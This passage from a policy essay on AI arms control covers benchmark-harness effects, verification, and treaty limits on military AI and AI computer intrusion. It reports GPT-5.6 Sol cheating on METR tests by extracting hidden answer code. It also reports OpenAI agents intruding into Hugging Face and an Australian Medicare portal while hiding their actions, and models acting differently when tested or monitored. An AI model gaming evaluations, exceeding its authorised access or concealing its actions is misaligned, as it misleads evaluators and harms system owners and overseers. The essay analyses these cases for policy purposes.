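|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. It did far better with reasoning turned off and OpenAI's features turned on than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. An agreement that banned models scoring above 80 per cent would have allowed or forbidden Astra depending on the harness.

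An older model shows the same effect. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when engineers changed two settings.

Such differences are easy to miss in public debate. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's score of 99.9 per cent circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent.

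The yield disputes of the 1970s and 1980s were easier in one respect, because each bomb had a single true yield and better knowledge of the rock brought estimates closer to it. Astra's score depends partly on the harness, so there is no one true figure. The higher figure is probably the relevant one for a rule about danger, since an attacker would choose the best setup available. But nobody knows what the best setup is, and OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

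Scoring rules can matter even more than the setup. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). A task's length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

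GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

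The top of the middle range is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It instead judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based mainly on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

The usual method makes sense for a test of programming, but it would be a strange choice for a cyber threshold, because breaking into where the answers are stored is close to the ability the threshold covers. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

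### Looking for a substance, looking for an ability

Developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, so OpenAI had already trained Astra when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. By then someone could steal the weights, or the model could do damage by itself, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats internal development and testing as a source of risk. Observers outside the company have no visible sign of when a model crosses the threshold.

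Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to look for. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty and watched every truck that left. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Each side could check such a reading against an agreed physical standard.

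Andersson Sundén and his colleagues write that, for AI, the question changes from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?" Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent of the neutron count for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, but their methods cannot yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

The contrast with chemical weapons is slightly overstated. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and inspectors sometimes have to judge what a factory intends to do with them, although they can at least agree on which chemicals it holds.

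Inspectors of AI would also have to keep changing their methods. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of six to 24 months. The inspectorate they propose would first monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites when something looked unusual. Even a body set up to judge capabilities would therefore start by monitoring compute as a proxy for them.

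### Standard tests, evaluators and margins

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Governments could specify the tests, the harness and the scoring rules in an annex to the agreement, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get the same score. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests that an international body, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could write and conduct standard audits. ARC Prize has taken a small step toward this by publishing labelled scores from both harnesses.

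However, a fixed test becomes less useful over time, because developers may train on it, even by accident, and models may reach the top score, as Astra did on OpenAI's first test of cyber attacks. Negotiators would need a supply of new questions kept secret from every developer. If the American and Chinese governments wrote the questions together, each would suspect the other of passing them to its own companies.

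Standard tests also do not establish whether the rule addresses the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model scores below a threshold does not show that the threshold is in the right place. They treat verifying test results as separate from checking that the tested model is the one the developer trained. Without the second check, a state could submit a weaker model and deploy a stronger one.

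Evaluators placed inside companies could help with that, because they could follow a model through its development and see how staff use it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much access an outsider can get now, and on what terms. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR also says a test before release cannot show whether models are learning to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors, and that finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

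An agreement could turn such access into a right, as the Antarctic Treaty did for its observers, but that would be a lot to ask of rivals. The Americans at Votkinsk lived outside the factory and examined what came out, while a Chinese evaluator inside OpenAI would work in the design office. Recruiting evaluators would also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for international weapons inspectors and perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers on leading models.

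The remaining remedy is to act before the evidence is firm. One such rule, "cannot rule out", led OpenAI to tighten its controls 25 days before it declared Astra Critical. A treaty could likewise set its limit well below the level that worries people.

METR's figures give an idea of how early development would have to stop to allow for measurement uncertainty. States might ban models with a time horizon above 40 hours and require the whole confidence interval to lie below that limit. Under METR's usual method, a model with a best estimate of 11.3 hours would already be at the limit, because the top of its interval is about 3.5 times the best estimate. If horizons doubled every four months, development would have to stop about seven months before the best estimate reached 40 hours. With cheating attempts left out of the data, the top of the interval is 160 times the best estimate, and the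 same rule would stop development 29 months early.

Wide margins also restrict harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and halt tasks unrelated to security. A company can loosen a filter that causes too many false alarms, but a state that had given up two years of progress would want the treaty changed.

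The margin governments would tolerate probably depends on the danger. They have already renounced biological weapons, so their armed forces would lose little from a rule against models that help to make them. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems is useful to the same governments for repairing their own networks and breaking into other people's. If states accept limits mainly where they give up little, the biological threshold should be easier to agree on than the cyber one.

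## Limits on how and where AI is used

A use limit restricts what people may do with an AI system, whatever its size or ability. Governments that adopted one would not have to estimate training compute or agree on a capability test, and they could keep their models for every other purpose. Rules on wartime use have a poor record, but governments have discussed them with each other more than any other kind of AI limit.

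### A human decision to use nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the United States and China had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

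This is an all-or-none limit, and both governments could state it in nearly the same words. But it covers only one step in a longer process. Sensors detect what may be an attack, computers and analysts judge whether it is real, advisers present options, a leader decides, and crews carry out the order. AI could do most of the work before the decision without violating the limit.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because the word "informing", which has no equivalent there, extends it to warning and advice. Somebody would still have to decide which actions are critical.

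The omission matters because a leader may have only minutes to decide and will depend on what the system reports. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer who received only a computer's conclusion might have had less reason to doubt it.

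According to Fujimoto and Benz, the US armed forces already plan to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI helps commanders interpret incoming information. The plan does not let a machine decide to launch. Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which researchers told five language models to act as national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. These were early models, such as GPT-4, playing a text game, so the results can't predict how a military system would behave, but they are a reason to care about AI advice as well as AI decisions.

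The Biden–Xi statement also does not specify which human must decide. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, was a precaution against an attack that killed the leadership. If someone had switched it on, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, the authority to launch would have passed to a few officers in a bunker. That arrangement would arguably satisfy the statement, because a person would still have made the decision.

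Outsiders cannot check any of this. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show what software a command centre runs or whether an officer reads a recommendation before approving it. Inspectors would have to enter one of the most secret parts of a country's armed forces, where they might learn how long its leaders need to respond and which communications an attacker should cut first. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is about as severe here as it could be. A forbidden nuclear test produces a detectable signal, but a forbidden launch decision might produce none until a nuclear war had begun.

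The rule may hold anyway, because most leaders do not want a machine to start a nuclear war. They give up little by promising to make that decision themselves. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

### From "nuclear" to "major"

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a wider rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second phrase describes a narrower rule, which would leave smaller operations to machines.

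*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American broadcaster VOA, reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says AI should always remain under human control but does not mention a military limit.

The 2026 understanding covers more than the 2024 statement but is much less clear. Governments can usually agree on whether a weapon is nuclear, but they could argue for years about which actions are "major". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained the term or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation, a question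 raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. If one approval is enough, a person could authorise a thousand strikes at once and still satisfy the rule.

A strict version would also take away some of the speed that armed forces want from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. He expects that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure will rely on AI recommendations.

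Russia did not join the promise in Shenzhen. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which Xi, Putin and Trump released on the same day, repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announces a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. Adding the 2024 sentence to the declaration would have been an easy way to include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

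### A box around an attack

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest, partly by limiting how long, over what area and on what scale they operate. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, used very similar language for these limits in their 2023 report and have kept it in the draft text they have negotiated since.

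An invented example shows what these limits do. A drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and examines a strip of ground 500 metres wide, so it searches 50 square kilometres an hour. It mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a military one and has enough ammunition to attack every vehicle it misidentifies. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

area searched × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × 0.01

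| Time limit | Area searched | Mistakes in a desert (0.01 vehicles per sq km) | Mistakes near a town (5 vehicles per sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 sq km | 0.0025 | 1.25 |
| 10 hours | 500 sq km | 0.05 | 25 |

The shorter time limit reduces mistakes by a factor of 20, and the choice of place reduces them by a factor of 500. False alarms are less likely in an empty area, as in Antarctica. A limit on scale would cap the damage, since a drone with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike.

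In other respects, a geographical limit on an attack is very different from a treaty zone. It confines weapons to an area instead of keeping them out. The Antarctic boundary is public, permanent and the same for every country. A commander would set a new boundary for each attack and keep it secret from the enemy, and it would expire when the attack ended. The experts' wording sets no maximum size, so two armies could both promise to limit geographical scope while one used an area five kilometres across and the other an area 500 kilometres across.

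An outsider who saw a strike would not know where the box was, so they could not tell whether the weapon had left it. They might not even know the weapon was autonomous, because public information does not always establish how far people took part in an attack, according to A News. The weapon's records might settle both questions, but the army that fired it would hold them. The rule is therefore better suited to a commander who wants to obey the law than to a rival who wants proof of compliance.

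Kilometres and hours keep their meaning as technology changes. But unlike a limit on area, a limit on duration alone would gradually weaken, because faster weapons would search more ground in the same time.

Mines are a precedent for limits on autonomous weapons because they also attack without anyone approving the target. A 1907 convention required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 1980 convention restricted where and how armies could use landmines, and CNAS counts those rules as a failure. In 1996 governments tightened them by requiring fences, marked perimeters and self-destructing mines. In 1997 many governments banned antipersonnel mines altogether instead of restricting them. Limits on an autonomous weapon would be harder to check than those on a mine, because an inspector can test a self-destruct fuse,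 but an army can change the permitted area in a drone's software before every flight.

Governments could instead create a real zone by forbidding autonomous weapons in, for example, a border strip. If they still allowed remotely piloted drones there, observers would have the same difficulty telling the two apart. A ban on all armed drones in the strip would be easier to monitor, but armies would give up more.

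### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible, though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

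Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

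The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. But the countries that opposed a binding mandate include some of the leading makers of the weapons. Autonomous functions are also already spreading through weapons in use, whereas nobody had put launchers on the seabed. Armies have a strong reason to want these functions because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human pilot.

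### Entering other people's computers

A third use limit would forbid AI systems from accessing anyone's computers without authorisation. This limit is appealing partly because a computer network has a boundary of sorts, which the owner sets by deciding who may enter. Many countries already criminalise unauthorised access, so negotiators would not have to invent the idea.

Negotiators would still have to settle some definitions. A company may hire testers to break into its systems, and an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) may go beyond the test it was authorised to perform. A human hacker may use AI for one stage of an intrusion and do the rest by hand. The treaty would also have to specify whether a state is responsible for an agent that a private company lost control of. These questions are manageable, and they concern what happened rather than what a model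 might be able to do.

Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly people notice a violation. The first involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the second a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When the intrusion happened | 11 to 13 July | June |
| When the victim's side knew | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | The government learned of it in September |
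| Who was responsible | OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it | The government said it was an OpenAI agent |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they did, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. So many agents may have been easier to notice than one. In the Australian case, the government did not find out for about three months.

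The incidents also show that noticing an intrusion is easier than finding out who caused it. OpenAI had records of its own agents and was willing to identify them. A government whose agents had entered a rival's network would have the same records but a strong reason to hide them. The victim would have to distinguish an AI agent from a human hacker, and a state's agent from a criminal's, using traces that the attacker may have altered. The two known cases also exclude any intrusions that nobody noticed, so the true average delay may be longer.

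States would give up a great deal if the ban covered their intelligence agencies, which routinely break into foreign computers. The 2015 agreement on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping banned only the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage, and still allowed ordinary espionage. The security company FireEye recorded fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had started in 2014, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The purpose of a theft was also hard to prove, since the same stolen file could help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer.

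A narrower ban might cover agents that act without a human order. Both superpowers would probably give up little by accepting it, because neither wants its software to start a crisis by accident. But investigators would have to establish whether a person had ordered the action, which is the same problem as with nuclear command. The superpowers could avoid this problem by banning any AI intrusion that disrupts a hospital or a power grid, whoever ordered it. That rule would be easier to apply, but it could be applied only after the disruption had happened.

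### Limiting what others can see

Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of technologies led them to expect little from inspections of AI. They advise states to limit observable behaviour where capabilities cannot be verified. Arms control has good precedents for this in the 1963 test ban and the 2022 pledge on anti-satellite missiles, which restrict tests but let states keep the weapons.

Another precedent is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships. Among other things, it barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's vessels. It did not limit the number or power of warships. It needed no inspectors because the crew of the threatened ship could see a violation. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

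The drawback of this approach is that other states can respond only after somebody has broken the rule. A capability threshold could in principle stop developers before anyone used a dangerous model, while a rule on behaviour leaves the model available and relies on the threat of punishment. How much this matters depends on the harm from the first violation. States had plenty of time to protest after a single atmospheric test or after a gun was pointed at a destroyer. Australia could still investigate the intrusion it had suffered and tighten its security three months later. States could not count on having time to respond after a machine had launched nuclear missiles or an AI agent had helped to release a new pathogen.

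Delay also weakens the threat. A state may take the risk if it expects three months to pass before its rival notices an intrusion, and more before the rival can prove who was responsible. Better logs and faster reporting by companies would shorten the delay without giving foreign inspectors any access.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments added the subject to their trade consultations and held the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are worded almost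 identically except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China calls it AI. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. Neither side has promised to refrain from anything as a result. The closest thing to a limit is the spoken understanding that the two presidents reached when they met in Shenzhen, outside the dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place, or to have published any agreed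 limit.

The incident channel is modest but useful because it could shorten the time between an intrusion and an explanation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. As of mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

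Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. American policy in November fits that view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the day after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
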